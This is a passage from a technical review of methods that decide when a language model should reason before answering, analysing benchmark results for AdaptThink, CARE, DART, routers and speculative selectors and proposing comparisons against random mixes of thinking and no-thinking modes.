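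The formula's weak point is its assumption that reasoning doesn't affect recall. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that it often does. They tested three models on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, the second of which fills fixed templates with names. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question with reasoning on and up to 100 with it off. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the gap often widened as k grew. The models had therefore stored some facts that they almost never produced when answering directly.

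Gekhman and colleagues found that complex questions in SimpleQA-Verified did not benefit measurably more from reasoning than the rest. About a tenth of the questions are labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning. The confidence intervals for the benefit overlapped between the two groups, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the interval on the complex questions included zero. With so few complex questions, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Gekhman and colleagues measured the benefit as the percentage improvement in pass@k, not the gain in points, and gave more weight to large k.

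That choice of unit matters, as another of their experiments shows. With reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6 percent of SimpleQA-Verified and 45.7 percent of EntityQuestions correctly. When they replaced each chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, accuracy rose to 26.2 and 55.4 percent. EntityQuestions, the easier set, gained more in percentage points (9.7 against 5.6), but SimpleQA-Verified gained more relative to its starting accuracy (27 percent against 21).

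Even an empty chain of filler tokens helps, probably because each extra token gives the network another pass in which to search for the answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then shrank.

Real reasoning chains did better than filler because they contained related facts. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it gave a wrong name at once, but got it right after listing the kings in order. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues pulled the facts out of each chain, deleted any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning off. This recovered most of the benefit.

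The same process can do harm, because the model may invent the facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning chains whose facts were all correct led to a right answer 41.4 percent of the time, while chains with at least one false fact did so 26.4 percent of the time. Hard questions make both false facts and wrong answers more likely, which explains some of that gap, but a smaller gap remained between chains for the same question.

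A model that fails to name the mayor in 1911 without reasoning may never have learned the name, or it may have learned it but need a few related names to recall it. The no-think difficulty is near 1 in both cases, but reasoning can help only in the second.

### When the facts are in the text

Multi-step questions gain more from reasoning when the model doesn't have to recall anything. In *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built OAKS, a benchmark in which a long text arrives in pieces and the right answers keep changing. One half uses simple synthetic stories of up to 128,000 tokens. The model answers the same questions after every piece, and all the facts it needs are in the text it has received.

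They ran Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on these stories with thinking off and on. The averages over the three models are:

| Type of question | No-think (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge: combine several facts | 28.1 | +15.4 |
| Counting | 41.1 | +8.6 |
| Tracking: follow one changing fact | 44.6 | +8.0 |
| Comparison | 50.5 | +14.5 |

(The text of the paper gives 8.0 for counting, but in its table that is the figure for tracking.)

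Kim and colleagues conclude that thinking helps most when a task is complex. Bridge questions fit this conclusion, since they are the hardest and gain the most. But comparison questions are the easiest in no-think mode and gain almost as much. Both types require the model to combine several facts, and this predicts the gain better than difficulty does. Gains also differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. On tracking, Qwen3-30B gained 16.7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 2.9.

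Theory-of-mind questions also come with all the facts, and there thinking seemed to fail on the most complex ones. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* includes HiToM, a set of stories in which characters move objects between containers while others are out of the room. An order-0 question asks where the object really is. Order 1 asks where one character thinks it is, order 2 where one character thinks another thinks it is, and so on up to order 4. These are the scores in percent:

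| Order | Qwen3-8B, no-think | Qwen3-8B, think | Qwen3-32B, no-think | Qwen3-32B, think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6 | 85.0 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 67.9 | 62.9 | 77.5 |
| 2 | 52.9 | 42.1 | 54.6 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 37.9 | 24.6 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| 4 | 36.7 | 20.8 | 40.4 | 44.6 |

For the 8B model, the loss in accuracy from thinking grows with each order from 2 up. The 32B model gains from thinking at every order, but the size of the gain follows no particular pattern. At order 3, the two models are equally accurate without thinking, but thinking lowers the 8B model's accuracy by 13 points and raises the 32B model's by 20.

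The paper attributes the losses to long deliberation, but its token limit is at least as plausible a cause. The standard setting allowed 2,048 tokens of output. The wrong answers of DeepSeek-R1, another model in the study, cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, roughly where such a limit would fall. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its overall score rose from 48.1 to 70.6 percent, well above the 55.8 percent it reached without thinking. The score could have risen because many of the original chains had never reached an answer, or because the model had been finding right answers and then abandoning them, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

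The answer format had a similar effect. HiToM offers a long list of possible containers, fifteen in one printed example. With the same stories and questions but no list, Qwen3-8B scored 62.9 percent with thinking and 51.0 percent without it, so a loss of about 8 points from thinking became a gain of about 12. The researchers found chains in which the model searched for reasons to pick one of the options instead of following the story. Going through fifteen options also uses tokens, so the token limit may have contributed too.

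### A selector tuned on mathematics

Developers usually train selectors on mathematics, where problems that look hard tend to benefit from thinking. GPQA questions also look hard, but the same pattern doesn't hold for them. Suppose a developer will accept up to 100,000 extra tokens for each additional right answer. With Qwen3.5-9B, thinking about every AIME 2025 problem stays well within that limit, while thinking about every GPQA question exceeds it by a factor of eight.

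AdaptThink's 7B policy, trained only on mathematics, uses thinking on about 0.4 percent of GSM8K questions and 84 percent of MMLU questions. The high MMLU rate may be reasonable, since thinking raised the original model's score on that benchmark by 12.2 points. If the original model had used thinking on a random 84 percent of MMLU questions, it would have scored about 61.4 percent. The trained model scored 63.6 percent, but training had also changed its answers, so the extra two points may have little to do with how it selected questions for thinking. Using thinking on nearly all unfamiliar questions protects accuracy but saves less computation.

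Another problem with probes is that the signals they read may be weaker outside mathematics. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how far a model's hidden states move from one token to the next, giving more weight to the layers that change each token most. In reasoning models, right answers tended to come with larger movements. The difference in movement between right and wrong answers was largest on GSM8K and MATH-500 and smaller on GPQA. On MMLU-Pro, it was large for mathematics and physics and much smaller for history and law, a contrast that format can't explain because all subjects share the same multiple-choice format.

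This measure uses the finished chain of reasoning to predict whether the answer is right, so it can't be used to choose a mode in advance and doesn't estimate the gain from reasoning. It does suggest why a probe built on mathematics might work poorly on GPQA, as the one Tan and colleagues tested did.

Before using such a selector on science questions, a developer should measure both modes on a sample of them. GPQA is small for this purpose, with only 198 questions. Sampling four answers per question in each mode would roughly halve the standard error of 3 points, which is enough to detect a gain of 10 points but not one of 2.

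GSM8K has plenty of questions but leaves thinking almost no room to raise scores, since even Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has no think mode, gets 94.5 percent of the questions right. GPQA will reach the same limit as models improve. If a model scored 90 percent without thinking, thinking could help on only 20 questions. For the strongest current models, outsiders can't measure the score without thinking if the developer no longer lets them turn reasoning off. They can compare low effort with high effort, but this measures the gain from more reasoning, not the gain over no reasoning.

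## Predicting the gain itself

A developer who has measured both modes on a few thousand questions could train a selector to predict the gain directly. Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *Learning How Hard to Think*, but used the extra computation to sample several answers from the model and keep the best one.

### The value of one more sample

Their predictor is either a small nonlinear probe on the last hidden state or a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model. They call it a difficulty model, but it outputs a list of marginal gains, meaning the expected improvement from each successive sample. For chat, they made the training lists by sampling eight replies to each prompt, scoring them with a reward model (a network trained to rate replies), and estimating how much higher the best of b replies scores than the best of b − 1.

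For mathematics and code, where an answer is right or wrong, they train the predictor to estimate only the success rate p of a single answer. Because they assume a perfect checker, the earlier formula for repeated sampling gives the gain from the b-th sample as p(1 − p)^(b−1). On these tasks, the method therefore predicts difficulty and converts it into gain, but no such formula links the no-think success rate to the gain from thinking.

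The software then assigns samples one at a time, each to the question with the largest predicted gain. Suppose three questions have success rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0, and the budget is five samples. The easy question gets the first sample, the middle one gets the other four, and the impossible one gets none. The middle question gets the last sample because its predicted gain there is 0.103, compared with 0.09 for a second sample on the easy question.

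With a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, this method performed as well as splitting the samples equally across problems and used 25 to 50 percent less computation, once the budget reached about eight samples per problem. Labeling took a lot of computation, with 128 answers to each of 15,000 training problems. The checker also had access to the right answers. A system with such a checker could sample one answer at a time and stop at the first right one. That would save computation on easy problems without predicting anything, but Damani and colleagues don't compare their method with it.

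The method worked less well on code. At larger budgets it did worse than an equal split, because the model never solved half of the problems and the predictor gave some of those a small chance of success. If the predictor gave an impossible problem a 1 percent chance, the formula would assign it 50 samples before a problem with a 30 percent success rate got its twelfth. Damani and colleagues fixed this by grouping problems with similar predictions and giving each group one budget, chosen from results on held-out problems. That version always beat an equal split.

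On chat, the saving was at most 10 percent, but even perfect knowledge of the gains would have saved only 15 to 25 percent.

Their routing test is the experiment most like choosing a mode. It sends each prompt to one of two answering methods, one of which uses more compute. The predictor compares the two directly by estimating the probability that the higher-compute method gives the better reply. In one version, that method was a search that used ten times as much compute, and the router achieved similar reward with 25 to 40 percent fewer calls to it. At some budgets, the router did better than using the higher-compute method every time, because the lower-compute reply is sometimes better and the predictor had learned to recognize some of those cases.

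### Why a difference is harder to predict than a level

Damani and colleagues compare each predictor's error with that of a constant guess and that of a perfect predictor. Predictors of success rates removed about 66 percent of the avoidable error on code and 60 percent on mathematics, but those for the two routing comparisons removed only about a third. The tasks also differ, so this isn't a clean test, but there is a general reason to expect comparisons to be harder to predict than success rates.

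The reason comes from the theory of mental tests, where researchers have long struggled to measure how much a pupil improved between two exams. If two scores have equal variance and the same reliability R, and they correlate at r, the reliability of their difference is

(R − r) / (1 − r).

With R = 0.8 and r = 0.7, the reliability of the difference is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. If each score has a variance of 1, 0.8 of it is real and 0.2 is error. The two scores share most of their real variation, so subtracting one from the other leaves a real variance of only 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.2. The errors are independent, so their variances add up to 0.4. The difference therefore has a total variance of 0.6, of which a third is real.

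A developer could estimate the gain by training one probe to predict success in think mode and another to predict it in no-think mode, then subtracting the second prediction from the first. Even if 80 percent of the variation in each probe's predictions reflected real differences between questions, two-thirds of the variation in the predicted gain could still be noise. This is because much of what makes a question hard in one mode also makes it hard in the other, and the subtraction removes this shared difficulty, which is the part the probes predict best.

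This calculation somewhat underestimates reliability for probes. Two probes that read the same hidden state probably share some errors, which cancel in the difference. If half of each probe's error variance were shared in the example above, the reliability of the difference would be 0.67. Reliability is also higher when the two modes succeed on different questions. At a correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.7, it is 0.71 even with independent errors.

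Training one probe on measured gains avoids the subtraction at prediction time but not in the labels. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) measures gain this way for a model that writes reasoning for a second, unchanged model to use. It samples K answers with the reasoning and K without, and subtracts the two success rates. The estimate is right on average, but its variance is

[p_T(1 − p_T) + p_N(1 − p_N)] / K.

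With eight samples per mode and both success rates near one half, the standard error of the estimated gain is 25 percentage points, compared with 18 for a single success rate. Reducing it to 5 points would take 200 samples per mode. A probe trained to predict the gain can average out much of this noise over thousands of training questions, but it needs more questions than a difficulty probe does.

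### Forecasts that failed on software repair

He, Wen and colleagues, whose software repair results count against choosing tasks by difficulty, also tried to forecast gain. They gave DeepSeek's chat model and GPT-4o the description of each fault and a file path, and asked for the chance that a basic system would repair it and the chance that a leading one would. The forecasts for each system correlated with its real success at up to 0.39. The difference between the two forecasts correlated with the real gain at between −0.07 and +0.05, which is effectively no correlation. The forecasts for each system were already weak, so the difference between them contained little information about the gain.

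They also trained a linear regression on text embeddings, vectors that a separate network computes to represent the meaning of a text. Its predictions correlated with gain at 0.11 on SWE-bench Lite and 0.13 on a second set of repair tasks. Its AUROC for identifying tasks with any gain was 0.49 on the first set and 0.34 on the second. The second figure is worse than guessing, which is odd given the positive correlation, and the predictions are not useful to a selector on either set.

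Both methods used the description of the fault rather than the hidden states of a model about to repair it, so a probe could still do better. But the gain here was the gap between strong and weak systems built on different models, and a single model's hidden states are unlikely to contain all the information needed to predict that gap.

A signal did appear after a system had tried and failed. On tasks where the first attempt was wrong, a checker without access to the reference solution scored that attempt, and the score predicted, with an AUROC of 0.65, whether any of the next seven attempts would succeed. Two different models used as the checker gave the same AUROC. One likely reason is that the gain is normally the difference between two chances of success, and knowing that the current answer is wrong sets one of them to zero. The gain from continuing is then just the chance of success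 from that point. However, He, Wen and colleagues knew which attempts had failed, and a deployed system would first have to find that out.

He, Wen and colleagues couldn't predict gain, so they dropped it from their selector and ranked tasks only by the predicted damage of a failure. With the same budget, this raised the success rate on the kind of task where failure does the most damage from 19.4 percent under random choice to 51.1 percent, but left overall accuracy unchanged. It is a sensible fallback when some failures do much more damage than others.

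### Which gain to predict

A predictor of gain also has to be trained on the right kind of gain. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, studied when to pass an example from a small classifier to a larger one that needs about eight times the computation. Both classifiers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, in 15 African languages. Neither writes a chain of thought.

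Gain here can mean either the rise in the probability that the classifier gives to the right label or a change in the chosen label from wrong to right. The two measures correlated at only 0.655, because a probability can rise a lot without changing which label is chosen. The larger classifier corrected the label on 24.7 percent of examples, made it wrong on 11.2 percent and made no difference to the rest.

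Different signals predicted the gain in probability and the change in correctness. Effective rank, which measures how many dimensions the hidden states of a text spread over, correlated with the gain in probability (−0.127) but hardly with the change in correctness (−0.027). The small classifier's confidence correlated with the change in correctness (−0.099) but hardly with the gain in probability (0.003). Ogunade first trained the router on the gain in probability and scored it on correctness. Training it on correctness instead raised its accuracy by 0.7 to 1.1 points at the budgets Ogunade singles out.

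All of these correlations are tiny, and the routers were correspondingly weak. When 60 percent of examples went to the larger classifier, choosing them at random scored 51.9 percent, choosing by confidence scored 54.3, and choosing by a combination of confidence and hidden-state statistics scored 54.5. The difficulty signals added only two or three points over random choice, and no router at any budget matched the 57.7 percent from using the larger classifier on everything.

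Ogunade is too optimistic in concluding from an oracle selector's 68.8 percent accuracy that the routing problem can be learned. The small classifier scores 42.6 percent on a task where guessing gives 33 percent, so many of its right answers are lucky. An oracle choosing between two classifiers with these accuracies and unrelated errors would reach about 76 percent, and nobody could predict most of its gain from the text.

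For language models, the gain from reasoning depends heavily on how the direct answer is obtained. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of getting direct answers from 36 models. They either asked for the answer alone, which doesn't stop a model from reasoning anyway, or began the answer themselves and cut it off after a few words. The most accurate model gained 2.7 points from reasoning when measured by the first method and 16.0 by the second. In about one in five pairs of models, switching methods reversed which model gained more.

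Even instructions about what to write after the answer can affect accuracy. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) tells models to answer first and justify afterwards. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's direct accuracy on GPQA from 43.6 to 58.7 percent, presumably because the model prepares for the justification while it is still choosing an answer. A selector trained on gains measured with one prompt could therefore be badly wrong with another, even for the same model and questions.

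### CARE: comparing short and long answers

He, Zhou and colleagues, who found that chain length matters mainly on partially solvable questions, built a training method on that finding. It estimates the benefit of length from answers that training produces anyway. For each question, CARE (Contrastive Accuracy Reward Estimation) takes the 16 sampled answers of a GRPO group, sorts them by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. An answer of length L then earns

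y + d · L/L_max,

with y and L_max as in the short and long rewards they tested earlier. The direction d is +1 if the longer half was more accurate, −1 if the shorter half was, and 0 if they tied. Difficulty doesn't appear in the rule at all.

He, Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on MATH and tested them on MATH-500 and three recent competitions. They compared CARE with a plain right/wrong reward and with ALP, a method that penalizes length more on questions the model usually solves. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with average tokens in brackets:

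| Model | Before training | Right/wrong reward | ALP | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1 (11,586) | 41.2 (9,049) | 42.3 (9,862) | 43.8 (8,154) |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.7 (11,078) | 54.8 (7,767) | 54.9 (7,389) | 57.4 (6,907) |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9 (11,200) | 58.6 (8,371) | 58.8 (8,292) | 59.6 (7,707) |

The headline saving of 37 percent compares the 4B model with its untrained version, and the right/wrong reward alone accounts for 30 of those 37 points. The comparison with ALP is more informative because ALP adjusts length by difficulty. CARE beats ALP by 1.5, 2.5 and 0.8 points and uses fewer tokens each time. A second training run could plausibly erase the smallest lead, but all three differences favor CARE.

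The signal for any single question is very noisy. If a question has a success rate of one half and length makes no difference, the two halves will still differ in accuracy 80 percent of the time, and CARE will then push length up or down at full strength. To check stability, He, Zhou and colleagues recomputed d from 8 of the 16 answers. When the full group gave a direction, the smaller group gave the same one only about three times in four, even though all of its answers came from the full group. Weighting the push by the size of the accuracy gap, a seemingly obvious remedy, slightly lowered average accuracy.

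A more serious objection, which also applied to their length curves, is that an answer may be long because the model is stuck. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025) note in *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* that longer chains are more often wrong in general. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2,000 tokens when it finds the right substitution, and otherwise uses 6,000 and fails. The shorter half will be more accurate, so CARE will reward brevity, but stopping the failed chains earlier wouldn't have made them right. The 6,144-token limit in training makes this problem worse, because a chain that reaches it has no final answer and lands in the longer half. If most chains on a question reach the limit, the rule can favor shorter chains even though the model needed more tokens.

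AdaptThink's comparison doesn't have this weakness, because its software assigns the mode at random by forcing the first token. CARE's preference for short answers may also teach the model to look for the substitution, which would help even though length was never the cause. The accuracy gains suggest that this happens, but they don't show that d measures what a longer chain would add.

### Trying first and deciding afterwards

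DART samples two no-think answers and thinks only if they differ, rather than predicting anything from the question. Lee and colleagues describe agreement between the two answers as a proxy for difficulty, and they test it by measuring how well it correlates with think mode getting the question right (0.56 for Qwen3-8B). That is the wrong test for choosing a mode, because it treats questions the model solves in both modes the same as questions it solves only by thinking, and a selector has to tell these apart.

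The gain on each side of the split follows approximately from the accuracies they report for Qwen3-8B. OlympiadBench is a set of 572 olympiad-level problems:

| Questions | No-think (%) | Think (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, drafts agree (390) | 91 | 88 | −3 |
| MATH-500, drafts differ (110) | 26 | 76 | +50 |
| OlympiadBench, drafts agree (298) | 82 | 84 | +2 |
| OlympiadBench, drafts differ (274) | 15 | 58 | +43 |

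On these benchmarks, agreement between drafts separates large gains from negligible ones well. Luck somewhat inflates the gains in the second and fourth rows, because two drafts that differ can't both be right and a third might have done better, but it can't explain most of a 50-point gap.

Agreement between drafts measures something closer to difficulty than to gain, but it works as a signal of gain for two reasons. When drafts agree, they are usually right, and thinking can't improve a right answer. When they differ, think mode usually succeeds, because few of these problems are beyond the model. Like Sonata's predictions of agreement, agreement itself misleads when the model repeats a mistake and when it guesses at a fact it never learned. In 36 of DART's 59 errors on MATH-500, both drafts gave the same wrong answer.

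DART scored 88.2 percent on MATH-500, compared with 85.6 for thinking every time, and used 35 percent fewer tokens, counting the drafts. On OlympiadBench it scored 69.8 percent against 71.5 and saved only 9 percent of tokens, because almost half the problems needed a chain of thought in addition to the drafts. On GPQA, agreement between drafts did not correlate with success in think mode (−0.009). Lee and colleagues attribute this to the four answer options, which make it easy for two drafts to agree by chance, and they exclude multiple-choice questions from the method's scope.

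DART's largest gains, up to 22.5 points on programming tasks, are inflated because DART checks whether two programs agree by running them on the same tests that later grade them. Every program it accepts is therefore correct by construction, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. When they gave the selector only half of each HumanEval problem's tests, 92.5 to 98.1 percent of the accepted programs were correct, and accuracy fell by at most 3.7 points.

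Manvi and colleagues let the model reconsider at every token. A language model's vocabulary includes some reserved tokens that it never writes, and they trained the model to use the scores of those tokens as a forecast. The forecast is a grid of probabilities over two things at once, how good the finished answer will be and how many tokens remain. Reading it takes no extra run of the network. The software uses it to decide which partial answers to continue, which to drop and whether to start new ones, by maximizing

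expected quality of the best answer − β · (a weighted average of total tokens and waiting time).

The first term makes this a forecast of gain. Two questions can be equally difficult, each with a success rate of one half, and still gain differently from a second sample. On the first, the model's scores separate good answers from bad ones, with half the answers scoring 0.9 and half 0.1. On the second, every answer scores 0.5. A second sample raises the expected score of the best answer from 0.5 to 0.7 on the first question but does nothing on the second, where equal scores give no basis for choosing.

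With Qwen3-1.7B, the method scored 65.8 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 53.1 percent for a majority vote with about the same resource use. On a mixture of four benchmarks, most of it easy, the method led by 1.2 points. Resource use here is 90 percent waiting time and 10 percent computation, which favors a method that runs up to eight samples in parallel over a vote of three samples.

Manvi and colleagues also tried applying a fixed cutoff to the same forecasts, dropping any answer whose expected quality fell below 0.4. This rule scored 43.3 percent on AIME, far below the full method and also below the vote, probably because almost every chain looks unpromising on hard problems and the rule discards the good ones with the bad. With a second model, though, it came within 0.2 points of the full method on the mixture.

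The forecasts are least accurate at the start, when a mode selector would need them. Before the first token, they put nearly half of the probability in the wrong cells of the grid, while at the end the model judges its own answer correctly 82 to 88 percent of the time. Manvi and colleagues also ran Qwen only in think mode, so the forecast covers what another chain of thought would add, not what the first one adds over a direct answer. Choosing between the modes would require a second forecast for the direct answer, and the selector would again have to subtract one uncertain prediction from another.

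## How to tell whether a selector chooses well

Papers on selectors usually report a model's accuracy and average token count with and without the method. Higher accuracy with fewer tokens helps the user, but it doesn't show where the improvement came from. The selector may be picking the questions that gain from thinking, or it may only be picking hard questions, whether or not they gain. Or training may have improved the answers themselves, in which case the choice of mode may hardly matter.

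### What a score is made of

Let s(x) be 1 if the selector sends question x to think mode and 0 if it doesn't, and let t be its thinking rate. The expected accuracy is the average of p_N + s·D over the questions, which splits into

accuracy = (average p_N) + t × (average D) + Cov(s, D).

The first two terms add up to the score the model would get if the selector picked the same number of questions at random. The last term, the covariance between choice and gain, measures how well the selector chooses. It is positive when the chosen questions gain more than the average question. Training can raise the score through the first two terms without changing the covariance.

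Difficulty doesn't appear in the formula, so a thinking rate that rises with difficulty is weak evidence that a selector chooses well. Suppose a benchmark has 100 hard questions, and thinking corrects the answers to 30 of them and changes nothing on the other 70. Two selectors each turn thinking on for 50 of the 100, so they have the same thinking rate on hard questions. If one picks all 30 questions that thinking fixes and the other picks none of them, the first adds 30 right answers and the second adds none. Picking 50 at random would add 15 on average.

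Zhang and colleagues argue that AdaptThink has learned to choose its mode by difficulty, and its rising thinking rate across the MATH levels does show that. They also point out that the trained model beats both of the original model's modes at most levels. But training changed the model's answers as well as its choices, so the gain may not come from good choices.

### Long chains that fail

Readers can make the same mistake with chain length. Wang, who compared people and models on visual puzzles, distinguishes "difficulty registration" (working longer on harder problems) from "deliberation allocation" (how a system distributes further work once a problem proves difficult).

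On the puzzles, the models' failed chains were about 2.2 times as long as their successful ones. Most of that gap comes from comparing hard puzzles with easy ones. Among attempts at the same puzzle, failed chains were only about 26 percent longer. But on a set of relational reasoning problems, the models' successful chains were longer when Wang analyzed the models separately from people, though each model made only five to eight errors there.

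Even a clear difference wouldn't show that the extra tokens were wasted, because some stuck chains may recover if the model continues. Wang therefore proposes an experiment that assigns token budgets at random. The same model answers the same question many times under different budgets, and a fixed procedure extracts a final answer when the budget runs out. The quantity to estimate is

P(right answer | budget set to b, model, question).

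Because the experimenter sets the budget b, a model that gets stuck can't increase it, and any rise in accuracy with b is an effect of the budget. If accuracy rises, long chains help on average, even though some fail. If accuracy levels off while the chains keep growing, the extra text adds little accuracy. With only two budgets, zero and unlimited, the difference in accuracy is close to the gain D. Bulut's restarts at four budgets approximate this design on a small scale.

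### The random mix

Measuring every question in both modes takes many tokens, and most papers don't publish results for individual questions. But the averages they do publish are enough for a rough test of a selector.

Let a_N and a_T be a model's accuracy in no-think and think mode on a benchmark, and n_N and n_T its average tokens. Thinking about a random share τ of the questions takes n_N + τ(n_T − n_N) tokens per question on average. To match a selector that uses n tokens, set

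τ = (n − n_N) / (n_T − n_N), which gives a mix accuracy of a_N + τ(a_T − a_N).

On a plot of accuracy against tokens, choosing between the two modes at random gives points on the straight line between them. A selector that only chooses between these modes is better than random choice only if it falls above that line.

The comparison by Ning and colleagues includes a router that needs no training. Qwen3.5-9B first judges each question's difficulty in no-think mode, using at most 256 tokens. It then assigns the question to full thinking, no thinking, or thinking capped at 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. The shares and the mix below follow from the published averages, and the accuracies are in percent:

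| Benchmark | Share thinking (τ) | Random mix | Router | Difference | Never think |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 61% | 85.7 | 85.8 | +0.1 | 86.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 93% | 68.9 | 73.3 | +4.4 | 53.3 |
| GPQA | 63% | 53.9 | 52.0 | −1.9 | 53.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 91% | 22.9 | 29.9 | +7.0 | 35.9 |
| Codeforces | 94% | 24.1 | 29.2 | +5.1 | 32.8 |

On MATH-500 the router does no better than chance. Its lead on AIME is between one and two problems out of 30. On GPQA it trails by about four questions, or two points, but a score on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so this isn't evidence that it chooses badly.

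A sharper comparison is possible because Ning and colleagues always take the model's most likely token. Each mode should therefore give the same answer every time, so only the choice of questions varies. If the two modes disagree on 40 of the GPQA questions, choosing at random would give scores that vary by about 1.5 points around 53.9, so the router's 52.0 is unremarkable by this comparison too.

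The shares inferred from token counts are approximate because of the capped option. Ning and colleagues report that the router sent about 60 percent of MATH-500 to no-think mode, while the inferred share is 39 percent. Both figures can be right if the questions sent to think mode had unusually long chains. On GPQA they report 93 percent in think mode, compared with an inferred 63 percent, probably because many of those chains were capped. With the reported shares, the mix would score 86.1 on MATH-500 and 54.4 on GPQA, and the router would still not outscore it.

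On the two programming benchmarks, the router beats the random mix by five to seven points. The mix is a weak baseline there, because it uses thinking on more than 90 percent of the questions and thinking lowers this model's accuracy on both benchmarks. Never thinking is more accurate than the router on both and uses about a third of the tokens. A selector should therefore also beat the better of always thinking and never thinking, unless it uses fewer tokens than that mode.

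Averaging over benchmarks can hide all of this. The router averages 54.0 percent over the five, compared with 50.9 for always thinking and 52.4 for never thinking. (The averages printed in the paper are about ten points lower for every method on this model, apparently because of an arithmetic error, but the differences between methods are unaffected.) A rule that thinks on AIME and nowhere else would average 55.7 with about half of the router's tokens. That rule is chosen with hindsight, but it uses only the name of the benchmark and treats all questions on the same benchmark alike.

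Training the router saved many more tokens but didn't clearly improve its choices. Reinforcement learning, which left the model unchanged, cut average use from 14,300 tokens to 5,000 while average accuracy stayed about the same. The trained router scored below the random mix by 0.9 points on MATH-500, 4.4 on LiveCodeBench and 2.4 on Codeforces, and above it by 0.9 on GPQA. On AIME it used 7,100 tokens per problem, fewer than either full thinking or no thinking, so it must have chosen capped thinking for many of the problems. The natural baseline for the AIME result is capped thinking on every problem, which Ning and colleagues don't report.

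### Prompts, routers and second attempts

Ning and colleagues compare routers with two other kinds of selector. A prompt-based selector is an instruction to the model to judge the difficulty itself and reason as much as the problem needs, all in one reply. A speculative selector first runs the model in no-think mode. If the model seems uncertain, the selector discards that answer and starts again in think mode. One version detects uncertainty by searching for about 55 words and phrases such as "wait" and "hold on", and another measures the entropy of the model's tokens.

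They tested the methods on six models. The table gives each method's lead in average accuracy over a random mix with the same token use. Where a method used more tokens than always thinking, marked with an asterisk, the comparison is with always thinking:

| Model | Prompt | Router | Speculative (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | +1.4* | +1.2 | +2.3* |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +6.1 | +2.9 | +4.9* |
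| gpt-oss-20B | +6.4 | −0.5 | +0.4* |
| Seed-OSS-36B | +5.1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | +7.3* | +2.7 | +8.4* |
| Kimi-K2.5 (1.1T) | +7.3 | +4.3 | +0.6* |

None of this helps the smallest model, which does best by never thinking. The router shows no skill on gpt-oss-20B and Seed-OSS-36B, the two models that gain the most accuracy from more thinking and would benefit most from a good choice. Speculative selectors usually use more tokens than always thinking, because the model often makes two attempts, one with thinking and one without. They did best on code. With Qwen3.5-9B, the entropy version scored 43.1 percent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 35.9 percent for never thinking, but it used four times as many tokens.

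Prompting looks best, but its lead may have little to do with choosing. With the selection prompt, Qwen3.5-9B scored 63.1 percent on GPQA, above its score in either mode. Sketch-of-Thought, another method in the comparison, never turns thinking on and asks for terse notes instead of full sentences. It scored 69.7 percent with 3,200 tokens per question, compared with 53.0 percent and 3,100 tokens for ordinary no-think mode, so a change of wording alone can move this benchmark by almost 17 points. The selection prompt also changes the wording, so a fair baseline would keep that wording but hold the mode fixed.

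That result also counts against Ning and colleagues' explanation for their router's failure on GPQA, that the model can't answer the questions in either mode. The model can evidently answer many more of them than the two standard modes suggest.

### Choosing and improving

Training changes answers far more than a prompt does, so it makes the two effects harder to separate. Simple arithmetic is sometimes enough to separate them. Thinking can raise accuracy on a question by at most 1, so sending a share t of the questions to think mode can raise overall accuracy by at most t over never thinking.

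AdaptThink's 7B policy thinks on 0.4 percent of GSM8K, about five questions out of 1,319. The original model scored 85.1 percent in no-think mode. If thinking turned all five answers from wrong to right, choosing when to think would raise that score to 85.5. The trained model scored 91.0, so at least 5.5 of the 5.9 extra points came from better direct answers. It also beat the original model's think mode, which scored 87.9.

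This bound is of little use when the policy thinks more often. On MATH-500, the same policy thinks on 23 percent of the questions and scores 11.4 points more than the original model's no-think mode. Good choices could in principle explain that gain. Separating the effect of choice from that of improvement within the modes requires running the trained model once with thinking always on and once with it always off. A random mix of those two modes gives the model's score without good choices, and the policy's lead over that mix is due to choice. The difference between that mix and a mix of the original model's modes that uses the same number of tokens is due to improvement. Tu and colleagues ran half of this test by forcing AutoThink never to think, and it lost less than a point.

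*CounterRoute* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with rewards and a loss adapted from Thinkless, and the resulting policy thought on 100 percent of the prompts, so it made no selection at all. Average accuracy still rose from 77.0 to 79.4 percent, and token use fell by 10 percent. A reader who saw only those two results could mistake the policy for a modestly successful selector.

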